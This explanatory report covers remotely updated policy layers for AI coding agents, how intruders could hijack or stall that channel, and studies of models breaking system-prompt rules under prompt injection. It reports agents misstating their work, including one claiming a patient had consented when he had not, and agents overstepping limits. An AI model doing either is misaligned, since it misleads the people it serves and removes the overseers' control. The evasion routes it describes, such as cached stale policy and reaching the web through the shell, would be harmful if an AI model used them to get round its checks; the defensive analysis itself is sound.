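# Remotely updatable policy layers for AI agents: control channel and attack surface

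## What is a remotely updatable policy layer?

A remotely updatable policy layer is the part of an AI agent system that holds the agent's rules and accepts new ones over a network while the agent is running. An administrator saves a rule in a web console, and software on thousands of machines fetches and applies it, often without a restart. Companies have managed laptops and phones this way for years. An important difference with AI agents is that some of their rules are plain English sentences, which a language model reads but may not follow.

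Rules for agents are ordinary commercial practice by now. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. They found that 14 let people write rules for the agent, 15 ask a person to approve individual actions, and 16 let people set boundaries, such as which directories the agent may open. (Those counts take in rules that a programmer keeps on a single laptop as well as rules that arrive from a central server.)

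### The agent and its runtime

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a company database. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, gives much the same definition, describing an agent as a system that relies on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. CISA (2026), a US agency and one of the six, noted when it released the guidance that such systems increasingly work in mission-critical environments.

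*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents work similarly. The software around the model combines the user's request and standing instructions into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model gives a final answer.

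The software that does all this is the agent runtime, which engineers often call the harness. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the runtime determines what enters the prompt and when, turns the model's output into actions, stores state between steps, and detects and recovers from failures. Changing the runtime can make an agent better at its work without changing the model. The runtime is also useful for controlling agents because the model never opens a file itself. The model produces a request to open one, and the runtime either opens the file or blocks the request.

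The system prompt is text that the operator gives the model before the user's messages to direct its behaviour. In the OpenAI interface that Bolin describes, every message has a role, and the roles rank in the order system, developer, user, assistant. The rank indicates how much weight the model should give a message, but nothing outside the model enforces it.

A policy is a set of rules on what an agent may do, must do or must not do, and the policy layer is the part of the system that holds and applies those rules. The policy channel is the route a new policy takes from its author to running agents. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that designers keep policy separate from the code that executes actions so that the same agent can run under strict rules in one department and loose ones in another, with no change to the model. The review also distinguishes settings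 by who writes them. Users express their own preferences, projects specify tools and commands, and organisations impose limits that no single project can override. Managed settings are configuration that an organisation imposes on its users' agents and that takes precedence over the users' own.

### Five thousand agents and one new rule

Suppose a company runs 5,000 online coding agents. An administrator learns that some agents have been reading live customer records while fixing bugs, and adds a rule that forbids access to the customer database.

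Suppose each agent checks for new policy once an hour, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does. If the checks are evenly spread, about 83 agents pick up the rule every minute, and all 5,000 have it within the hour. Nobody has to visit a machine or ask a programmer to install anything.

But "the rule" could be any of three different things by the time it arrives, and which one it is determines how much protection the company gets.

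### Text, enforced rules and execution settings

The simplest update is **instruction text**. The runtime adds a sentence such as "do not access the customer database" to the prompt, and the model reads it along with everything else there. Text is easy to write, and a model can apply it with some judgment. For example, it may recognise that the ban also covers a spreadsheet exported from the database. Some rules can only be expressed as text. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) split the agent instruction files of 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements, and classed 1,361 of them (64%) as policies and the rest as description. Of the policies, 17% concerned only how the agent reasons or communicates, such as a rule to explain its reasoning before making changes. Ordinary software cannot check whether an agent follows these rules.

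A policy written as text depends entirely on the model's compliance. Wang and colleagues compare relying on it to "asking the agent to promise to behave". A model can disregard its instructions when a user gives a plausible reason, or when a document it reads contains planted commands, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

An update can instead carry **enforced rules**, which a rule engine applies. A rule engine is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses actions by fixed rules. Here the company sends a machine-readable entry that names the database server, and the engine then refuses the model's requests to connect to that server, whatever the model's reasons and whether or not it has read the rule.

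An engine needs exact names, but people seldom write rules that way. Zheng and colleagues found 1,127 policies that software could in principle check, and only 26.4% spelled out every command and location involved. Another 64.2% used phrases that make sense only to someone who knows the project, and 9.4% depended on the task in hand. An AI pipeline sorted the policies, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100 statements. Developers wrote these rules for their own projects, so the shares for company-wide policy may differ. To enforce a rule that bars agents from "the customer database", for example, somebody has to translate that phrase into a list of servers, including the reporting copy and last night's backup. The engine will let an agent into any server the list omits. Rules that block tools can leave similar gaps. Anthropic warns administrators that if they block an agent's web-fetching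 tool but leave the shell open, the agent can still reach any web address through the shell.

Some products fall between these two. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes a checkpoint, in preview release in November 2026, where a company's lawyers write rules in plain language and a second model, separate from the agent, checks each proposed tool call against those rules and the user's request. If the model rejects a call, the checkpoint mechanically replaces it with a denial. Google cautions that the model's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run before enforcement. This could suit the company with the database, since the model can interpret "customer database" where a rule engine cannot, but it is less reliable than a refused connection.

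The last sort of content is **execution settings**, which redirect traffic or start programs. The administrator might send all of the agents' network traffic through a company proxy, a relay server that records connections and blocks those to the database. The update might also name a program that runs after every file edit and searches the file for customer records. Security teams have good reasons to want both. But anyone who can write an execution setting for these 5,000 agents can run a program on all of their computers. A careful, well-trained model offers no protection against a malicious setting, because the machine applies it without involving the model.

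Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the administrator's guide to the remote channel for Claude Code, describes a single channel that can carry instruction text, permission rules, programs to run and proxy addresses, all of which an organisation's owner edits in the same place. Anthropic lets instruction text take effect without the user's approval, reasoning that it is not a command and that the runtime still checks permissions for any tools the model then uses. Programs and proxy addresses bring up a dialog that the user must accept, and if the user refuses, Claude Code exits. This distinction is sensible, but it relies on a user being present to answer the dialog. In an unattended session, no dialog can appear, and the settings apply for that run without approval.

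A single change may need two of these forms at once. Bolin explains that when someone changes the permissions of OpenAI's coding agent in the middle of a conversation, the runtime also adds a message to the prompt describing the new permissions. Without it, the model could run into a restriction it hadn't been told about, and Zheng and colleagues report that unexplained refusals from the operating system confuse agents. If the message came without the change in permissions, it would describe restrictions that the runtime doesn't enforce.

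### Why operators want to change rules from a distance

The alternatives to a remotely updatable policy layer are slow. A company can change an agent's behaviour by retraining the model, but few companies own the model they use, and those that do need time to train and test a new version. Restoring an old version also takes time, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows for ChatGPT, a chatbot rather than an agent. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed a model update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. By Sunday the company was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

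An administrator could instead reinstall the software on every machine, but some people postpone updates and some sessions stay open for days. A policy channel avoids most of these delays, which matters when agents are already reading customer records. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, most policy changes reach running sessions without a restart, and users' own settings cannot override them, except in a few security-sensitive cases where a user's stricter value still applies.

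### Why the same ability is worth stealing

A small edit can have effects that its author did not foresee, even when the author is honest and careful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to the system prompt on 16 April 2026 to make the agent less wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problems. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The line shipped with a software release, not through a customer's policy channel, but it made the product measurably worse for its users for four days, and a one-line policy update could do the same.

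The channel gives more options to someone who intends harm, because it delivers an instruction to copy the customer database in the same way as a ban on using it. An early example came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began volunteering claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. Anthropic advises administrators to let only trusted staff edit the central settings, because a change applies to every user in the organisation.

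### Signatures, and what happens when the channel goes quiet

An agent runtime that receives a new rule needs a way to tell whether it is genuine. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that the file has not changed at all since. The signer computes the mark from the file's contents with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If each of the 5,000 runtimes held the company's public key and discarded any rule without a valid mark, an intruder who broke into the server that stores the rules could not forge a new one. However, a valid signature does not show that the person using the key was authorized to use it. A thief with the private key could still forge a rule, and so could an intruder who logged in as the administrator, if the console automatically signs whatever the administrator saves.

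A runtime also needs a way to handle being unable to fetch or check the policy. It can fail open, which means carrying on without the policy, or fail closed, which means stopping. If the company's agents fail open, a network fault (or an intruder who causes one) leaves them running without the ban on the database. If they fail closed, the same fault halts 5,000 agents at once, which may be what an intruder wants. Many systems reduce the problem by keeping the last policy they received. Claude Code does this by default. If it cannot fetch the settings at startup, it uses its stored copy, and on a machine that has never received one, it starts without the remote settings. Administrators can make it exit instead, but Anthropic cautions that nobody will then be able to start the program while its server is unreachable. A stored copy would still contain last month's rules, but it would lack the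 ban on the customer database, which was added this afternoon.

The administrator's ban protects the company only if it reaches the agents, covers every copy of the data, and models still follow it after encountering a reason not to. An intruder's rule would reach the agents by the same route and would also override the programmers' settings. At 83 agents a minute, it would be in force on about 830 agents ten minutes after the intruder saved it.

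## How does a new rule reach agents that are already running?

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are coding agents whose makers offer companies a central policy channel. In all three, a rule that an administrator saves stays on a server until each client (the copy of the program that a user runs) fetches it. How soon a ban on the customer database takes effect therefore depends on how often clients check for new rules and whether sessions that are already open apply them.

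The table compares the three products as of late 2026. It is based mainly on Anthropic's guides, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* and GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*. OpenAI's guide is imprecise about open sessions and out of date on failed fetches, so the Codex entries on those two points are based on other evidence, given below. "Device management" means the software an IT department uses to configure all of a company's laptops.

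| | Claude Code | OpenAI Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may edit | Owners of the organisation's account | Holders of the Codex Admin role | Enterprise owners |
| When clients fetch | At startup, then hourly | At startup, if they hold no valid copy | At sign-in, then hourly |
| When open sessions change | Within an hour, for most settings | Probably at the next start | Within about an hour; cloud tasks at the next task |
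| What clients store | The last policy fetched | A signed copy that expires | The last policy fetched, normally used for an hour |
| Which source wins | Remote, then device management, then local file | Remote, then device management, then local file | Device management, then remote, then local file |
| If the fetch fails at startup | Use the stored copy; with none, start without remote policy | Use an unexpired copy; with none, stop | Use an older stored copy |
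| Stricter option | Exit unless a fresh fetch succeeds | None needed if the client already stops | Restrict or block use until a fresh fetch succeeds |

### From the administrator's screen to an open session

In Claude Code, an Owner edits and saves the policy in a web console. The console checks the text against a published list of valid settings, but the Owner can save despite a warning because the list may lag behind the newest release. A client with a stored policy applies it as soon as the client starts and fetches the new one in the background.

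When a machine has no stored policy, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for one if the user is signing in as the program starts. Otherwise, according to Anthropic, the session opens while Claude Code is still fetching the policy, so the agent can work briefly without the company's restrictions.

GitHub keeps the Copilot policy in a repository, a versioned file store normally used for code. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* tells enterprise owners to commit each change to the repository's default branch, and recommends this route for companies that want review and a history of changes. In August, GitHub (2026) suggested that companies also let all their users propose changes to the rules for their own teams. A proposal has no effect until someone merges it, so in practice anyone with permission to merge into that branch can set policy for the company's agents.

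GitHub's announcement *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes a client that fetches the policy whenever a user signs in and refreshes it every hour. Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on remote servers, instead picks up changes when someone assigns it a new task, according to GitHub, so a task already under way finishes under the old rules.

In Codex, an administrator needs the Codex Admin role to open the page where a company writes its managed configuration, according to *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party guide. The guide advises companies to assign the role through their central login system so that they can trace who holds it. OpenAI states that requirements apply immediately to matching users once an administrator saves them. But the same guide describes a client that first checks for an unexpired stored copy and uses it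 if there is one, so "immediately" can only mean that OpenAI's server starts sending out the new version at once.

Codex sessions that are already open probably don't pick up new rules. *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (joeflorencio-openai, 2026), a code change from May, describes cloud-managed settings as snapshots that the client pulls and doesn't reload while it runs. The change covers ordinary configuration, not the requirements that users can't override. However, *Codex CLI v0.137.0 Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) describes both as parts of the same cloud layer, and OpenAI says that the command-line client reads changes made through device management at its next launch. If requirements work the same way, a session that a programmer opens at nine keeps the rules it had then until it closes, and someone would have to restart it to impose the database ban sooner.

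The products also differ in whether a rule must go to everyone. OpenAI lets administrators write separate requirements for different groups, and a user in several groups gets only the first matching set. GitHub supports separate files for teams. Anthropic's two guides are inconsistent. According to one, groups on the Enterprise plan can have separate configurations, but according to the other, settings apply uniformly across the organisation. An Anthropic administrator who wants to try a rule on a small group first would need to check which applies to their account.

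### When two policies reach the same machine

Many companies already set rules through device management before they start using a remote channel, and the two can conflict. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranking source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose a company has forty rules in device management, and an administrator adds the database ban in the web console as the company's first remote rule. The ban takes effect, but most of the forty rules stop applying.

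Claude Code reads a few settings, mostly restrictions, from every source that an administrator controls, so a block on a particular tool server survives even if it is in a source that Claude Code otherwise skips. Administrators can also tell Claude Code to merge the sources. Merging combines lists of permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, so a permissive old file can weaken a strict new policy. By default, Claude Code gives no warning about the sources it skips, although its status screen lists them.

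By default, Codex merges policies field by field, according to OpenAI. It uses the remote policy's value wherever one is set and takes the rest from device management and local files. The administrator in the example would keep all forty rules, except any that covered the same field as the ban.

Copilot ranks device management above the remote policy. When GitHub (2026) announced the device-level channels in July, Copilot used only the settings from the highest-ranking channel that supplied any. By November, this rule no longer covered every setting. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, the guide for its VS Code editor, explains that the highest-ranking source still determines most settings, but that permission rules from different sources combine restrictively. The agent can't perform an operation that any source forbids, and an operation can skip human approval only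 if every source that lists approval exceptions includes it.

These orders matter most when someone has taken over the remote channel. With Copilot, the intruder can't lift a ban that the company set through device management. With Claude Code's default, the intruder's policy replaces most of the device policy, and with Codex it replaces every field the intruder chooses to set. Ranking the remote policy first lets an administrator overrule a dangerous device setting within the hour, without waiting for another team to redeploy it. Copilot's treatment of permissions keeps most of this benefit, because a remote ban still adds to whatever the device policy forbids, and only changes that loosen the rules have to wait.

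A policy also applies only to runtimes that read it. VS Code can host Claude and Codex agents alongside Copilot, but those agents can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. Microsoft therefore turns both off on any machine where the settings apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

### Why Claude Code holds back part of its stored policy

A stored policy can contain a proxy address, which creates a problem at startup. Claude Code needs to contact Anthropic's server to learn whether the stored policy is still in force. If it applied the stored proxy address first, that request would go through the proxy.

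Suppose the proxy address belongs to an intruder who briefly controlled the console, and the administrator has since deleted the address from the server. Each laptop's stored copy of the policy still contains it. A proxy normally can't read or alter encrypted traffic, but the same stored policy could also make the client trust a certificate authority, which vouches for servers' identities, of the intruder's choosing. The intruder could then answer the client's request with the old policy. The client would take this as confirmation that its stored copy is current and keep using the deleted address.

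Claude Code withholds certain stored settings until the server has confirmed the policy for that session. Anthropic lists proxy and certificate settings, the addresses of model providers, login credentials, and the variables that set where the program looks for its configuration. If applied earlier, a stored credential could make the client sign in as a member of a different organisation and fetch that organisation's rules. Most other stored settings, including bans, apply at once. If the fetch fails, the withheld settings stay withheld.

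The precaution causes trouble for companies whose laptops can reach the internet only through a proxy, because the client needs the proxy's address to fetch the policy that would supply it. Anthropic's solution is to set the address on the machine itself, for example through device management. Values set that way aren't withheld.

None of this helps while the intruder still controls the console, because the server will confirm the malicious address as the current policy. Once the administrator has removed the address, a restarted client makes its first request without it. A session that is already open keeps the address until the next launch, because only then does Claude Code apply the removal of this kind of variable.

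### What Codex does when it cannot fetch the policy

According to OpenAI's guide as of June 2026, Codex fails open. If it has no valid stored copy of the managed requirements and the fetch fails or times out, it continues without them.

Codex's public source code contradicts the guide. The first version of the feature, from January 2026, did fail open, and its developer listed failing closed as work still to do. In a later version, fetching fails closed for Business and Enterprise accounts. The client makes up to five attempts within 15 seconds, and if none succeeds, it reports an error and doesn't load its configuration.

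The most recent evidence agrees with the code. *Agentic Configuration Management* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the client refuses to continue when it can neither fetch the cloud requirements nor find a valid stored copy. This August guide is weak evidence by itself because it ranks device management above cloud policy, the reverse of OpenAI's own order for requirements. Together with the code, though, it suggests that the client very likely now fails closed. The June guide probably still described the January version. A company that needs to be certain can test this by starting Codex on a disconnected machine with no stored copy.

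The client itself signs the stored copy when it saves the file. This signature helps the client detect a corrupted or altered copy, but it doesn't show that an authorised administrator wrote the policy. A separate check confirms that the copy belongs to the signed-in account.

### How quickly a rule spreads, and how quickly a bad one does

If the company's 5,000 clients all stay open and their hourly checks are evenly spread, the share that has a new rule after *t* minutes is *t*/60. So 1,250 clients have it after 15 minutes and 2,500 after 30. Each client waits between zero and 60 minutes, and the average wait is 30 minutes.

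Real checks are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If most of the staff start work between 9:00 and 9:15, and each client checks hourly from startup, nearly all the checks fall in the first 15 minutes of every hour. A rule saved at 9:20 would reach almost no clients before 10:00 and almost all of them by 10:15.

A harmful rule spreads at the same rate, and clients receive its correction the same way. If an administrator accidentally lets agents delete customer records and reverses the change 15 minutes later, 1,250 clients will already have the bad rule. Each keeps it until its next check, an hour after receiving it, so the last client drops the rule 75 minutes after the mistake. In total, agents spend 1,250 hours working under it.

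On average, the total time that clients spend under a bad rule is the number of clients multiplied by the time the administrator takes to reverse the rule, so checking more often does not increase the total. With a check every five minutes, all 5,000 clients would receive the bad rule, but each would keep it for only 15 minutes, and the total would again be 1,250 hours. A useful rule would arrive after two and a half minutes on average instead of 30.

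Frequent checks therefore help with honest mistakes that do their damage gradually. But an intruder may need only a moment on each machine, perhaps to start a program that copies files. The damage then depends on how many machines the rule reaches before someone withdraws it, and in this example faster checks raise that number from 1,250 to 5,000.

An earlier version of Codex's public code refreshed its stored copy of the rules every five minutes and let it expire after 30, so a new session would start with rules at most half an hour old. But if open sessions keep their old rules, there is no fixed limit on how long a new rule could take to reach them. That delay would also slow an intruder, whose rule wouldn't reach an open session until the programmer restarted it.

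### Failing open or failing closed

When a machine fails to fetch the policy, it can usually fall back on a stored copy. The choice is harder if it has no copy or the copy is too old to trust.

Failing open is reasonable when the policy mostly sets preferences, such as a default model. It is hard to justify when a remote rule is all that keeps an agent out of customer records. Stopping the agent loses some working time, but the company can recover from that more easily than from a data leak.

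Failing closed also interrupts work less than it might seem to, because Claude Code normally fetches its policy from the same Anthropic address it uses to reach the model. If that address is unreachable, the agent can't work whether the company chose to fail open or closed. Failing closed causes extra stoppages only when the policy fetch fails and the model is still available.

Users reported such a failure on OpenAI's forum in August 2026. In *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, they said Codex had blocked its browser because it couldn't verify an administrator's policy, even though they had personal accounts. One of them traced the fault to a leftover setting on his computer that pointed to a program that no longer existed, and removing the setting fixed the browser. A company with 5,000 clients could face many such cases after one faulty release, and users would be told to contact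 an administrator who had changed nothing.

GitHub, like Anthropic, lets customers choose to fail closed. With that option on, Copilot's command-line client and desktop app restrict the affected operations after a failed fetch, and VS Code blocks all Copilot features until a fetch succeeds. For either company's product, the customer should deliver the option through device management or a local file, because a new machine won't have a remotely delivered setting until its first successful fetch. Anthropic exempts the login commands, since an expired login may be the reason the fetch failed.

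The option is awkward to withdraw in an emergency. Claude Code stores it with the rest of the policy and applies it at the next start. If the policy service then fails, the administrator can't switch the option off remotely, because the change would have to come through that same service.

Anthropic can now also impose a milder requirement itself on some Team and Enterprise logins, which lets a session start from a recent stored copy of the policy but not without any policy. This seems a better default than either extreme. The important decision is then how old the stored copy may be. With a limit of 30 minutes, blocking the fetch can't keep a new rule from new sessions for long, but a 40-minute outage could stop people from starting work. With a limit of a day, people can start work during almost any outage, but someone who blocks the fetch can keep this afternoon's database ban from new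 sessions until tomorrow.

Even the strict settings apply only at startup. Claude Code's hourly refresh fails open, so an open session that stops receiving updates keeps working under its old rules. Anthropic confirms that this also holds for companies that run their own policy gateway, where a client exits if it can't fetch the policy at startup. To firmly cap the delay, a company would have to end any session that had gone too long without a successful check.

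A policy may also arrive safely but be unreadable, perhaps because of a typing error. Anthropic's Claude Code handles errors one setting at a time, so that one mistake doesn't stop every agent or void the whole policy. It discards most invalid entries and applies the rest. Where a setting has a single restrictive value, such as a lock on who may grant permissions, it treats an unreadable entry as that value. If it can't read a list of forbidden actions, it also withholds the list of permitted ones, so that agents never receive permissions without their limits. A few settings deliberately fail open, including the minimum program version, where a mistake could lock out the whole company. GitHub's command-line client forbids users to skip approvals if it doesn't recognise the value of the setting that controls this.

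A company can keep its essential bans in device management, which works without a network, and use the remote channel for changes. If a fetch fails, the agent still has the essential rules. Under Claude Code's default order of precedence, however, the first successful fetch of a remote policy would override most of those device rules, so the administrator has to repeat the bans in the remote policy or turn on merging.

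## Do rules written in the system prompt bind an agent?

A rule in the system prompt, unlike one in a policy engine, works only if the model follows it. Models follow written rules most of the time, but the rate depends on the model, where the rule is placed, and whether the agent can finish its task without breaking the rule.

Wang and colleagues found that 5 of 14 production policy layers rely only on the model's own compliance, including Claude Code's instruction file, Cursor's rules files, instructions embedded in agent skills, and the planning instructions of the coding agent Devin. Because they count layers rather than products, Claude Code appears again for its list of blocked commands, which does not depend on the model. They also found that how strongly a rule is enforced depends largely on who writes it. End users write plain sentences and get the weakest enforcement, while developers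 and administrators can write rules for an enforcement engine.

### How models learn to rank instructions

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank the sources of the text in a prompt, which they called the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user, conversation history and tool output, such as a web page the agent has opened. The model should follow every instruction except those that conflict with one from a higher-ranked source. If the system prompt bans access to the customer database and a programmer asks the agent to query it, the agent should obey the ban. If the programmer asks for a new unit test, the request doesn't conflict with the ban, so the agent should follow both.

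Training of this kind uses examples to make the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reports that later researchers have added reinforcement learning on collections of such conflicts, as well as signals in the input that mark where each passage came from.

The model acquires only a tendency to follow the ranking, because nothing outside the model enforces it. The model also has to work out what counts as an instruction, which depends on context. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, an email asks for details of a project. The email is only information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but if the user wants the agent to answer new emails, it becomes a request that conflicts with a company rule against sharing project details. Training can't cover every such case.

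Kariyappa and Suh divide obedience into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one prevails, and writing a response that follows that decision. They read three models' written reasoning to see which step failed first. To vary the difficulty, they put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. Failures generally rose with the number of exchanges. Qwen3.6-35B failed mostly by choosing the wrong instruction when the two were close together, and increasingly by missing the system rule altogether when they were far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules came mainly at the last step, when its reasoning was right but its answer broke the rule. In one case, a model wrote that its answer must not contain a secret code and then included the code.

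A smaller test found that a model can recognize when a request conflicts with its rules and still break them. The system prompt told Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept the rule 61.7% of the time when one exchange came between the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked the same model only whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it was almost always right. Using each model a second time as a checker cut rule-breaking by 81% to 99% across three models, although the reduction for GPT-5.3 was only 45% when attackers adapted to the check.

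### Rules in the system prompt

McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer wrote 2,323 test cases with conflicting instructions and ran 32 model configurations on each case five times. When the system prompt contained a rule and the user asked for something that would break it, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. When the user set an ordinary task and a tool returned text meant to change it, the models kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time. The models succeeded on more than 96% of control cases without a conflict, so the tasks themselves were not the difficulty.

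Scores varied widely around these averages. GPT 5.4 kept system-prompt rules in 98.3% of cases, and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. A good score on one part did not guarantee a good score on the other. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% against users but only 61.2% against text from tools. A company that tests its policy by having staff ask for forbidden things would therefore learn little about how an agent handles a document with planted commands. These models are at least a generation behind the best ones on sale in December 2026, which may do better.

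The kind of rule also mattered. A ban on one named tool held in 89.5% of cases and limits on what a tool may act on held in 91.5%, but a ban on all tools held in only 53.2%. The database ban from the earlier example resembles the narrower rules. If it held as often as they did, about one in ten direct requests for customer records would still get through.

Strengthening a plain rule, for instance by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. A version that also prescribed the exact refusal scored 85.0%, but a model could fail it just by refusing in the wrong words.

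The effect of wording varied greatly by model. Without a detailed warning in the system prompt, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both scored about 31% on resisting planted text in tool output. With the warning, Grok scored 88.9% and Nova 35.2%. An administrator who sent that warning to a fleet running different models would solve most of the problem on some machines and almost none of it on others, and would see no sign of the difference on screen.

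In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) of Salesforce tested newer models on longer jobs. They built simulated customer-service, sales and travel systems in which an agent talks with a customer and changes realistic records. Of the 555 tasks, 165 included prohibitions, such as a tool the agent must not call or a record it must not alter. Sixteen models attempted each of these 165 tasks, and 2,408 of the 2,640 trials (91.2%) passed every prohibition check. Trying to call a forbidden tool counted as a failure even if the tool rejected the call.

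The agents in this benchmark took their instructions from prompts the operator wrote for each business area and type of job, so the result is fairly good evidence about operator-written rules. But a pass does not always mean that the model obeyed. The surrounding software showed the agent only some of the tools at each turn, and an agent can't misuse a tool it isn't shown. An agent that got stuck early would also pass. Only 66.8% of the trials also met all the other requirements of the task, and in 644 trials the agent broke no prohibition but failed to do the job properly. The rate at which agents obey when tempted to break a rule could therefore be below 91.2%.

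Some rules concern an agent's manner, which software cannot easily check. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) compared a career-advice chatbot's behavior with its system prompt across all 17,930 turns of its conversations with trial participants. The chatbot kept to a cap on reply length, but it praised participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, despite instructions not to flatter and to challenge people gently. The pattern was the same under two versions of the system prompt. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and used no tools, so the rates themselves are weak evidence about current agents.

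Models can also follow rules that software cannot check by counting. In McCauley and colleagues' test, they followed rules about permitted topics and opinions most reliably, at 93.8%, although judging compliance with these rules takes some interpretation. This may be because a topic ban requires the model to hold back, whereas an instruction to challenge users conflicts with its training to please them. Failures to follow rules about manner are hard to notice in practice. Anyone can see that a reply is too long, but noticing a lack of gentle challenges requires reading hundreds of conversations and comparing them with the prompt.

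### Rules from earlier in the conversation

An agent that works all day may be acting on a rule it received hours ago. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 cases in which a user states a safety rule, moves on to other things and later returns to the original task. Nobody tries to mislead the agent in these cases. In one, the user tells the agent to ask for approval before deleting any email, and later asks it to carry on cleaning the inbox.

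Conversation length alone did not make GPT-5.5 break the rule more often. The agent finished the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs, both in short conversations and in long ones where the user's new request repeated the rule. In long conversations without this reminder, the rate rose to 12.4%. In 11.5% of cases, the agent behaved safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. That figure was between 6.8% and 9.1% for four other large models and 27.8% for one small model.

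This suggests an easy improvement, which is to have the runtime repeat a rule whenever a task might involve it. Shen and colleagues built a system that does this and also checks each action before it runs, and they recorded no such failures with GPT-5.5. They did not test rules in the system prompt, which rank higher and might last longer. Kariyappa and Suh's results give some reason to doubt that they would, since the system prompt's rule weakened in their tests as the conversation grew.

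### Rules in files and workplace documents

Coding agents usually read an instruction file from the project's repository when a session starts. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test some of the plentiful advice on writing these files. McMillan gave the agent one simple rule, to begin every function with a fixed marker comment. In control sessions without the rule, the agent never added the marker. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule's file. None of these made a detectable difference to compliance. The study found evidence that length and contradiction have no effect, but for position and number of files it only failed to find an effect.

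This is mildly good news for administrators who want to add a rule to a long policy, at least when the rule is as simple as this one. The type of work mattered more, with compliance differing by 26.2 percentage points between two of the coding tasks. Within a session, the odds that the agent would add the marker fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 90% compliance (odds of nine to one) would drop to about 83% after ten more functions. The decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed it during the analysis and had not set out to test it, so it needs confirmation.

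Rules that interfere with an agent's task are harder to follow than one that only requires a marker comment. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) studied such rules in *BABA-Bench*, using agents that arrange medical care. They turned 47 real cases into simulations in which the agent must contact clinics, insurers and suppliers, and get the patient's consent before sharing anything. General guidance on consent was in a document that the agent could choose to open. Once the agent had opened it, the text stayed in a case file that the software included in the system prompt.

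Of 1,974 runs with 14 models, 921 reached every required outcome, but the agent broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Agents that read the guidance still had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for agents that did not. The agents chose whether to read it, so the ten-point gap may partly reflect other differences between the runs.

An agent can follow a rule at one point in a run and misapply it later. In one run, Claude Opus 5 asked a patient for permission to contact his primary care office, and he agreed. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said he had consented, although he had agreed only to contact with the first office. Rule-breaking runs were on average longer than clean ones, even when Vasudevan and colleagues compared the same model on the same case, so haste was not the cause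 in general. Much of the problem was finding a legitimate way to complete the task. When the researchers gave two models a verified plan, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other.

Sometimes an agent cannot finish a task without breaking a rule. If a programmer asks it to reproduce a bug that appears only with live customer records, for example, the agent can only stop and say that the database ban prevents it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 97 workplace scenarios of this type. The rule appeared either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's request, but never in the system prompt. The researchers ran each version with and without persistence, meaning instructions to work until the task is complete and automatic messages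 that send the agent back to work if it stops early.

| Where the rule stood | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

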